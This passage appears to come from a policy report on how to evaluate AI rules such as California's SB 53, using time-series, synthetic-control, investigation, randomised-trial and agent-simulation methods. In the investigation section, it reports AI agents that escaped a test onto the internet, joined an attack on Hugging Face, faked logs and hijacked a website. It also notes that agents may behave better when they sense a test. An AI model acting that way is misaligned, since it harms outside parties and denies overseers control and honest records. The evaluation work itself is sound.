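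### Following a count over time

When a rule covers everyone on the same date, researchers can compare its results with the trend beforehand. Interrupted time series analysis fits a line to the earlier data, extends it past the start date and looks for a departure:

outcome = starting level + trend × months + jump + change in trend × months since the rule

The jump measures the immediate effect, and the change in trend measures any effect that builds up or fades. This method improves on a plain before-and-after comparison because it allows for an existing trend. It assumes that the old trend would have continued without the rule and that nothing else affecting the outcome happened at about the same time.

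#### A hospital in Abu Dhabi

*The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (Devkaran and O'Farrell, 2015) applied the method to a 150-bed hospital accredited in December 2009. The study followed 27 quality measures for 48 months, 12 before accreditation and 36 after.

Three quarters of the measures were improving significantly before the inspection, and almost half improved more slowly or got worse after it. Three years later, performance was still about 90%, about 20 points higher than at the start. The researchers concluded that preparing for accreditation had raised quality and that most of the gain had lasted.

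That is plausible, but the 12 earlier months were a poor baseline because the hospital was already preparing for accreditation. The model assumes that the climb in those months would have continued without accreditation, so almost any later levelling-off appears as a negative effect. For one measure, the share of patients whose pain was properly reassessed, the fitted line starts at 33% and rises by seven points a month. It passes 100% in the tenth month, before the hospital was accredited, so the actual rise had to slow.

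Reported medication errors also dropped straight after the inspection. The hospital had started a separate project to reduce them three months earlier, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. Staff may also have made as many errors as before but reported fewer.

#### Why AI incident counts are harder

AI use and ability do not follow a straight line. Suppose recorded incidents start at 20 a month and grow by 10% every month because companies run more agents. They reach 57 in month 12, when a rule takes effect. A straight line fitted to that first year predicts 94 incidents in month 24. If the rule has no effect, the actual number will be 179, and the rule will appear to have nearly doubled incidents. A rule that prevented 30% of those 179 incidents would leave 125 and still look harmful.

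A curve would fit better than a straight line, but researchers would need to know the growth rate precisely. Growth of 8% a month leads to about 144 incidents in month 24, while 12% leads to about 222. Counting incidents per million agent sessions removes the effect of growing use, though the agents in those sessions will also have become more capable.

Two other events could also have changed how companies behaved during SB 53's first year. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that, by October 2026, AI companies were starting to adopt a federal self-regulatory framework and California was using a subpoena to investigate OpenAI. The recommendations that the Governor of California released in November would expand incident reporting, so the number of reports could jump even if the number of incidents did not change. If reporting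 is expanded, the state should continue to publish a separate count under the old definition.

It should also fix how to count repeated failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as unsettled, including what to do when one model causes harm in many separate deployments. A change in counting method halfway through a series could look like an effect of the rule.

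*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) makes a before-and-after comparison for SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish any materially changed safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Zhu measured the share of changes to companies' commitments that a reader could not clearly identify from the company's own account of the revision. This share was 60% across three revisions before the law took effect and 67% across five revisions afterwards.

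Zhu rightly says that these numbers support no causal claim. Only two companies appear both before and after the date, and Anthropic's figure rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The comparison also leaves out xAI, which published no account of its revisions in either period. If all of xAI's changes count as unidentified, the figures become 69% and 72%, and the increase shrinks by more than half. The outcome also differs slightly from what the law requires, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing each change.

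A time series is most convincing when a rule works immediately and the outcome is common. If a law made AI agents ask permission before entering outside systems, researchers could compare the number of unauthorised entries in the two weeks before it began with the number in the two weeks after. If entries had been growing by 10% a month, the second count would be less than 5% higher without the law, so a 30% fall would stand out. Researchers could also track a kind of incident that the law should not affect. If those incidents fell by 30% too, something other than the law probably caused both falls.

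### Building a comparison from several others

Sometimes no single state or company resembles the one with the rule, but a weighted average of several without the rule does. This average is called a synthetic control. Researchers choose the weights so that the average closely follows the state or company with the rule before the rule begins.

The best-known example is a study of California, which in 1989 raised its cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and started a large anti-smoking programme. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller compared the state with a "synthetic California", a weighted average of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. Cigarette sales in the two were almost the same until the programme began. By 2000, California's were lower by about 26 packs per person a year.

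The arithmetic for an AI rule would be similar. Suppose that in the year before a rule, a covered company had 30 incidents, Company A had 20 and Company B had 45. A mixture of 60% A and 40% B also gives 30. The year after, A has 30 incidents and B has 50, so the mixture gives 38. If the covered company has 34, the estimated effect of the rule is 4 fewer incidents.

The mixture should match the covered company over a long period before the rule, because many mixtures can match a single year by luck. The rule should also not affect the companies in the mixture. Researchers usually check the result by repeating the calculation for each comparison unit as if it had the rule. In this check, California's drop in smoking was unusual compared with those of 38 other states. With only four comparison companies, the covered company would have the largest change one time in five by chance.

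Frontier developers are poor candidates for this method because an average of smaller companies can never match one that is larger than all of them, and because competitors copy one another's safety practices. A national rule on how hospitals or schools use AI is a better candidate, provided that several other countries have collected the same figures for years.

### Investigating a single incident

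An investigation can provide evidence about a rule even when there is nothing to compare statistically. Investigators reconstruct an incident step by step and ask whether the rule would have changed a specific step. British doctors, for example, have confidentially reviewed the deaths of women in pregnancy and childbirth since 1952, partly to find out whether different care might have saved them.

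The attack on Hugging Face shows how the method would work:

| Step | Possible rule | Would it have changed this step? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet from a test | Tests must run without a network connection | Yes, if the company complied |
| About 1,200 agents find a shared message board | Outsiders must test the model | Only if they had tested large groups of agents beforehand |
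| About 700 agents join the attack | The company must be able to shut its models down | It might have shortened the attack, if staff noticed in time |
| The state receives a report | SB 53's 15-day deadline | No, because the attack fell outside the law's definition |

This is more useful than asking whether regulation would have prevented the attack. It also shows that a reporting rule usually cannot prevent the incident being reported, so any benefit would have to come from the report of an earlier one. OpenAI's agents had hijacked the German website two months before the Hugging Face attack. A broader reporting rule could have helped if OpenAI had discovered the hijacking in time, the state had read the report and someone had then tightened the tests. An investigator would need evidence for each of those steps.

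California's lawsuit against OpenAI argues that the company's lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that researchers would never see. But each side will select the evidence that helps it, and a court may decide who was responsible without considering which general rule would have worked.

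#### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools an agent could use. The reporting form under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers much less: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. That information is enough to alert the state but not to work out a cause. A law could keep the first report short and require companies to preserve everything else.

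Investigators should interview staff and collect records from victims as well as checking logs, because logs can be faked, as they were in the Hugging Face attack. Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

#### Guarding against hindsight

Once people know that something went badly, the mistakes leading to it look obvious. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of real cases, and varied only whether the patient's injury was described as temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists were about 30 percentage points less likely to rate the same care as appropriate when the injury was described as permanent.

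Two teams should independently judge how a rule would have affected each incident, choosing from fixed answers such as "would have prevented it", "would have shortened it", "no change" and "cannot tell". They should also judge a few rules that nobody thinks relevant, such as a requirement to label AI-generated pictures when the incident was a break-in. If they decide that such a rule would have prevented the incident, they are too ready to credit rules with an effect.

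Investigating only failures creates another problem. Suppose that in eight of ten incidents, no human had approved the agent's action. That sounds damning, but if humans approve only a fifth of all actions, it is exactly what chance would produce. Investigators need ordinary sessions for comparison, as in the case-control studies that helped link smoking to lung cancer. If 40 of 100 randomly chosen sessions without an incident also lacked approval, the ratio of the odds is:

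(8 ÷ 2) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) = 6

When incidents are rare, this means unapproved sessions are about six times as likely as approved ones to end in an incident. With only ten incidents, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 30. The estimate could also mislead if humans mostly approve the safest tasks, so investigators should compare sessions with similar tasks and permissions.

### The data that the state laws will produce

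AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The laws will accordingly produce far more information about what companies disclose than about harm. Under SB 53, it looks like this:

| Information | Who sees it | What researchers could do with it |
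|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and revisions | Everyone | Track how companies' commitments change |
| Reports on new frontier models | Everyone | Count how often outsiders took part in testing |
| Individual incident reports | State officials, who may share them with other authorities | Investigate causes and compare deadlines, if given access |
| Yearly incident summary | The governor and legislature | Follow totals, without linking them to companies |
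| Assessments of risks from companies' internal AI use | State officials, normally every three months | Check for warning signs before an incident, if given access |

The biggest gap is in data from before the laws. Zhu could compare companies' frameworks because companies had published them voluntarily for years. But nobody collected incident reports under SB 53's definition before 2026, and California started on the same day the rule began to affect companies. Its incident data therefore cannot show a trend without the law.

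In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues argue that governments should check companies' claims about both risk and how well their safety practices work. They note that California still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be. That decision will partly determine what researchers can learn later. For example, if each company describes its outside testing in its own way, researchers will struggle to count it. Adding a short standard table to every model report, with the number of outside testers, the days of access and the serious problems they found, would take little work.

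The states could also combine their records. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would let officials match reports of the same incident, but it would not create a control group, because the pooled reports would come from the same few developers.

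### Which method suits which rule

The best method depends mostly on how many organisations a rule covers and whether its effects stay with them. Where a lottery is feasible and acceptable, it is still better than anything in this table:

| Kind of rule | Strongest feasible method without a lottery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State rule for local users of AI, such as hospitals | Difference-in-differences with states that have not yet acted | States that act first may already differ |
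| Duty for businesses above a certain size | Comparison of firms near the threshold | Says little about much larger firms |
| Rule that changes an online service on one date | Interrupted time series over a few weeks, with an unaffected outcome for comparison | Misses slow effects |
| National rule for schools or hospitals | Synthetic control made from other countries | Needs years of matching data |
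| Published safety frameworks for frontier developers | Tracking of documents before and after | Shows what companies promise, with weak evidence of cause |
| Outside testing of frontier models | Blind retests of each model before and after the outside testing | Developers might have fixed the same faults anyway |
| Incident reporting by frontier developers | Tracing of what each report led others to repair | Cannot count the incidents prevented |
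| Network isolation or emergency shutdown | Drills, and investigation of incidents and near misses | Depends on judgement and honest records |

A government should choose its method and main outcome before seeing the results. With eight methods and several outcomes for each, supporters and opponents of the rule could probably each find a combination that favours their side if they chose afterwards.

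California should also start measuring before the rule begins. It has not yet made independent safety testing compulsory, so it can still record how much outside testing companies arrange voluntarily, what the testers find and what the companies fix. The state will not be able to collect this baseline once every developer has to comply.

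## Experiments on people and AI agents that test a rule's assumptions

Even with a good baseline, California will have only about ten large developers to study. But most AI rules rest on assumptions about how people use AI or how AI systems behave, and researchers can often test those assumptions in randomised experiments without applying the rule to any company.

Take a rule that developers must filter out requests for help with biological weapons. Releasing models at random without filters would be unethical, but the case for the rule depends on narrower beliefs:

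- People with little training do dangerous laboratory work better with AI than without it.
- A filter removes most of that help.
- Developers keep the filter working after release.

Experiments with volunteers doing harmless tasks can test whether AI helps them and whether a filter removes that help, but testing whether developers maintain their filters requires studying real developers.

### Giving some people AI and others none

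*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on tasks meant to represent the skills needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' usual safety filters removed, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

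Everyone took the same four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The researchers had registered in advance that their main outcome would be completion of a core set of three tasks. They counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having completed the set.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have done anything from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

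The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a trial would need about 320 people per group to reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

There were also signs that AI helped a little. People with AI got further through most of the tasks, and an analysis the researchers added afterwards suggests that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but much better evidence that eight weeks with mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent, since 73 of the 77 did not finish.

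#### Why benchmark scores had suggested otherwise

Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions for AI models. On one, OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the trial's authors. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI also helped novices with tasks done entirely on a computer, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

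Before the laboratory results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 specialists and experienced forecasters to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median predictions were that 12% of people would finish without AI and 27% with it. At that rate, about 21 of the 77 participants with AI would have finished, but only four did, so the forecasters underestimated how hard the tasks were. But their predictions imply that AI would multiply the completion rate by about 2.25, and the trial does not rule that out.

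Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and the laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may not have used the models well either, as 40% of those with AI access never uploaded a picture to the model.

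Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later read the participants' conversations with the models and found a simpler reason: the models often gave bad advice. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could find that AI helps more.

These explanations matter for policy because they will go out of date at different speeds. A new model can correct bad advice as soon as it is released, but people may take much longer to acquire manual skill. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended. A government that cited the result today as evidence that AI does not help novices would be relying on a test of models that developers have since replaced several times.

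#### What the trial's author and other researchers recommend

The METR post draws five lessons for policy, chiefly that companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a trial like this takes months. The author therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether quicker benchmarks can be trusted between trials. This works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. Once anyone can download a model's weights, a trial that finds a danger six months later comes too late.

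Staffing is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, within the range of what leading biology benchmarks cost, but it took a team of four people more than a year. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts would be harder still, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. The author wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

The post also warns that a trial can understate the danger if participants are slow to learn to use AI, so governments should not rely on trials alone. Companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop. The same reasoning favours adopting a cheap rule without waiting for a trial.

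In the forecasting study, 65 people answered again after learning the trial's outcome. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they were asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that 25% finished with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. A government could ask its own advisers such questions before paying for a trial, to decide how much the result should matter. If no plausible result would change their advice, it should spend the money on something else.

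Control groups are becoming harder to recruit. METR (2026) repeated an earlier trial of whether AI speeds up software developers and judged the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refused probably gain the most from AI, so the trial would understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

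For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials and heard about similar problems. Models change halfway through, control groups can easily get hold of AI, and participants differ widely in how well they use it. The interviewees' suggestions included saving fixed versions of models, agreeing on what control groups may use, and giving everyone the same training. One interviewee complained that studies confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it after a few years of practice. Decisions about releasing a model usually depend on how well people will use it later, which a short trial cannot measure directly.

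*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for these trials, including fixing the model version and stating which people, tasks, settings and AI systems the findings apply to. The findings of Hong and colleagues apply to novices working alone for eight weeks with the models of mid-2025. They did not fix the version, and participants could use new models from the three companies as soon as they came out. That was reasonable for finding out what people can do with current AI, but the models available in August were not quite the same as those in June.

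#### From the danger to the rule

Nobody in the trial used a filtered model, so it tested whether there is a danger but not whether filters reduce it. A third group with filtered AI could have tested that. If people with unfiltered AI did much better than people with only the internet, and people with filtered AI did not, the filter would have removed the help. Such a trial would need tasks that far more than 7% of people can finish, or it would have low statistical power, as this one did.

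Even a clear result would not settle whether a rule requiring filters works. Volunteers have little reason to spend weeks trying to get round a filter, as a real attacker might, although researchers could offer a reward for succeeding. The trial would also test a properly installed filter, so a regulator would still have to check that companies install theirs properly and don't loosen them when customers complain that harmless questions are refused.

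### Assigning rules to teams of AI agents

Companies increasingly give work to teams of AI agents, which are much easier to experiment on than companies. A researcher can set up the same team 60 times, change one rule in half the copies, and compare the results within days.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the main experiments, one agent acted as project manager and divided a programming job among eight others. They ran each version of the team about 30 times with each model and compared it with a single agent doing the whole job.

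Each job had a safety goal and a business goal that could not both be met. One job called for a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The other job called for a program to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many readers but contain almost no misinformation. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught in the first job and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second.

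Teams generally did worse than single agents on safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent on the sepsis job but only three points lower on the news job. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one job, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another job.

The researchers then tried changes to how the team was organised. The table shows the gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models:

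| Change | Sepsis program | News program |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| One agent named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead could change any part of the program, whoever had written it. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work, then gave it to the other agents with their tasks. Safety improved reliably only when the team had both a safety lead and a specification. On the news job, naming a lead made no measurable difference, and the group chat did slightly better. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

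Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix a harm they had noticed. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job but only 16% on the news job. These percentages are weaker evidence than the table, because the researchers randomly assigned how each team was organised but the agents decided whether to test.

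The safety scores also need careful interpretation, because a sepsis program that treated every patient would score perfectly but a hospital could not afford to use it. The researchers think the written specification worked mainly by making agents more cautious, which is helpful only up to a point.

The sepsis comparison also has a statistical limit, because its 1,054 runs came from only five models, and runs of the same model resemble each other, as claims from the same city do. Naming a safety lead raised the sepsis score by 79 points with Claude Mythos Preview and lowered it by about one point with Claude Opus 4.1. More runs would measure those two effects more precisely, but they would not show how a sixth model or another company's model would respond.

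#### One shared agent or one for each person

A different problem arises when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving everyone with teams in which each person had a separate agent. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family. In every setting, people wanted more than was available, so the agents had to set priorities or compromise.

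The figures here are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could send each other messages:

| Setting | Measure of success | Shared agent | One agent per person | A change that helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | Telling all agents the order of priority |
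| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Instructions not to put off urgent patients |
| Friends sharing an order or booking | One person's special request met | About twice the team's rate | About half the shared agent's rate | Blocking payment until the agent has read its messages |

With the extra instructions, the clinic team reached 95% and overtook the shared agent. However, what worked in one setting could fail in another. A lead agent helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead agent pay for the group's order made almost no difference.

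The experiment on group orders shows why even simulations need a control group. The researchers repeated failed runs with a lead agent in charge of payment, and 47.4% succeeded. When they repeated failed runs without changing anything, 45.5% succeeded, so most of the apparent improvement was regression to the mean. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%, well above the rate for unchanged runs.

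More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Claude Opus 5 agents that could not message each other did better than those that could (81.0% versus 69.5%), perhaps because they could all already read the shared patient notes. A rule requiring agents to communicate would have lowered that team's performance.

#### What agent experiments can tell a regulator

These experiments can show whether an instruction changes what particular models do, and regulators can use them to rule out weak ideas before any company has to comply. A regulator considering whether to require a safety lead on every team of agents would learn from the two papers that the rule should specify the lead's responsibilities and powers, and that a lead alone may not be enough.

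Incident reporting would suit this method well. In simulated firms, researchers can see everything the agents do, so they know the capture rate exactly. They could tell the agents in half the firms to report every unauthorised login and the agents in the other half to report only those that cause damage, then count the logins each group should have reported but didn't. This would test whether agents recognise and report their own incidents under each definition.

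An experiment on AI agents would not test the people in charge of them. Agents in an experiment follow the instructions in their prompts, but a law applies to a company, whose managers decide what to put in those prompts. Managers might name an agent as safety lead but give it no power to delay a release. Human staff may also hold back an agent's report because they fear a fine. Agents may behave better in a simulation if they recognise it as a test.

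A sensible next step would be a trial at firms that already use teams of agents. Half would have to name a safety lead and give it a written specification, and researchers would search a random sample of sessions from every firm for incidents. The simulations could help set the trial's size, but it would be risky to assume that real firms will see gains as large as 30 points.

These experiments can also require a lot of computation. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with teams of Claude Opus 5 agents involves about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. That is still a much smaller undertaking than a two-year trial with hundreds of firms.

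### Simulating the effects of a policy

Some researchers use an AI model to simulate a policy's effects. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to three possible harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had already suggested measures against each harm, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. The 31 measures against political manipulation can be combined in 2³¹ ways, or just over two billion.

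The method starts with short stories about a harm set about five years in the future. A model rewrites each story as if a certain combination of measures were in force. Another step uses a model to rate how severe the harm is in each version and how many people it affects, on a scale from 1 to 5. The combination then gets an overall score:

score = α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

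The researchers estimated the costs themselves, and members of the public had rated how much they wanted each measure. Policymakers are meant to choose the weights α, β and γ. Two billion combinations were too many to score, so the researchers searched for good ones with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixed the best combinations found so far and made small random changes.

The weights made a large difference. When all three were equal, the best combinations contained only one or two measures and reduced the severity rating by 1.28 points on average. When only harm counted, they contained 11 measures on average and reduced the rating by 1.76 points, so about ten more measures lowered it by less than an additional half point. The researchers considered some of those measures illegal or technically impossible.

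#### The check against human judgement

To see whether the model rated stories as people do, Barnett and colleagues asked 109 Americans to rate 18 of the stories. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 is a perfect match. With only 18 stories, these figures are rough, and the true correlation for severity could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

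In an earlier and larger set of stories, the human raters hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.07 on a measure where 1 is full agreement. The correlations can still be high because averaging many people's ratings cancels out much of their disagreement. But few individuals may share the average opinion that the model predicts.

The check also shows only that the model can judge how bad a story will seem to readers, not that the story correctly predicts what a policy would do. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived, not actual, reductions in harm. The model writes the second version of each story to show the harm reduced to some degree, so the method is poorly suited to finding a policy that does nothing or backfires. A story about Kenya's clinic grades would probably have shown patients reading the flyers and choosing better clinics, but few patients in the actual trial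 noticed the grades.

Simulation is therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist. Barnett and colleagues intend it to be used before more expensive methods such as randomised trials. It can quickly show which measures are popular and inexpensive, and whether a ranking stays the same when the weights change. Researchers will need evidence from real companies to find out whether companies comply, what compliance costs them and whether harm falls.

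Researchers could check how far to trust such simulations by applying them to health rules already tested in trials. They could describe Kenya's inspections or Medicare's payment rule to a model, ask it to predict each outcome, and compare its predictions with the trial results. The model's training data may include those results, so a fair test would use trials whose results were published after the model was trained.

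## Moving from a trial to a national rule

A trial at real companies can answer many questions that a simulation leaves open, but even a clear success shows only that the rule worked for the firms that took part, under the enforcement they received. When the rule covers the whole country, its effect may shrink or disappear. Surgeons still disagree about whether this happened to one of the best-known safety measures in medicine.

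### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, the antibiotics and a count of the sponges. The surgical team confirms them aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Deaths fell by almost half. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks, and the WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

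Two later studies found smaller or less certain effects on deaths:

| | Eight hospitals | Norway | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after | Stepped rollout across five specialties in two hospitals | Before and after, in 101 hospitals |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 2,212 and 3,083 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 19.9% to 12.4% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
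| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |

Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, support from its managers, a full-time data collector and a visit from the researchers, and used the checklist in no more than four operating rooms. The study had no control group. One hospital was already completing all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients before it adopted the checklist. That figure did not change, but the hospital's complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork might explain this, because the checklist also requires staff to introduce themselves and discuss the operation. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect).

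The Norwegian trial, which Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues describe in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, is better evidence because a lottery decided the order in which the specialties started using the checklist. Its headline result was a fall in complications from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the lower figure leaves out the 27% of operations in which staff did not complete the checklist. With those operations included, the rate was 12.4%. These figures imply a rate of about 15% when the checklist was incomplete, which is still well below 19.9%, so completing the checklist may not account for the whole fall.

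*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, identifies a change in the mix of operations as another problem. Orthopaedic surgery came first in the draw, and its share rose from 33% of operations before the checklist to 55% of those with a completed one. Orthopaedic patients had fewer complications than most others. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the checklist. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only five specialties.

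#### Why Ontario's result was different

In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in the three months afterwards. The odds of death fell by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise.

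Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped to develop the checklist, argues in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the study was too small to detect a change in deaths, partly because many of the operations carried almost no risk. About a fifth were eye operations. Urbach and colleagues reply that a study of more than 200,000 operations had enough statistical power. The study was large enough to rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller benefit that would still be useful. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

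Low patient risk does not explain the gap either. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, slightly higher than in the eight hospitals. It fell by only about 8%, to 1.58%.

Weak implementation is a more plausible explanation. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but those figures were self-reported, typically by a staff member such as an operating-room nurse. Gawande notes that English hospitals also reported near-universal use after a mandate, but observers found staff following the critical elements in only 9% of cases. Ontario's ministry did not require formal team training, and Gawande says there was none, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme.

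The original estimate may also have been too high. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Urbach and Dimick call the checklist's public success a triumph of selection bias. In South Carolina, for example, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, but the programme had no overall effect across the state. Haynes and Gawande reply in the same article that the hospitals most able to improve still need a tool for doing so.

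Scotland spent several years supporting its hospitals through a national safety programme that included a surgical checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths there fell by 37%, with no similar improvement among other patients. The programme also included other measures, so the fall cannot be attributed to the checklist alone.

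Both explanations are probably partly right, but Ontario's data cannot show how much each one matters. The province's hospitals adopted checklists at different times over more than two years, so the ministry could easily have learned more by drawing lots for the order and sending observers to a sample of operating rooms.

### Effects that were never as large as they looked

Sometimes an effect seems to shrink only because the first estimate was too large. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined nudges, small changes such as a reminder or a simpler letter that are meant to influence behaviour without forbidding anything or changing prices. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised take-up of the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American government units, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points.

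DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between academic and government results to selective publication, made worse by small samples. In an earlier version of the paper (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), the typical academic trial had 484 people per group and could reliably detect only an effect of 6.3 percentage points or more. The typical government trial had about 10,000 people per group and could detect an effect of 0.8 points. More than four times as many academic papers had a best result just above the significance threshold as just below it, which suggests that many disappointing trials were never published. The government units had kept records of every trial.

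Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person, while the government units relied on letters and emails. The comparison therefore does not measure what happens when a government expands a particular nudge, though it shows that published results are a poor basis for a forecast. People asked to predict the average effect in the government trials gave a median of 4 points, but those who worked on nudges for a living said 1.95.

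Registering every trial of an AI rule before it starts and publishing every result would guard against selective publication. If ten states tested a reporting deadline and only the two with impressive results published them, Congress would expect far too much from a national deadline.

### Pilots in favourable places

Governments may also choose pilot sites where a policy is likely to do well. Since the 1980s, China has tested policies in selected regions before deciding whether to extend them. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) traced 633 of these experiments and found that more than 80% took place in areas economically better off than the rest. Nearly half of this bias came from politicians' incentives, such as local leaders' hopes of promotion.

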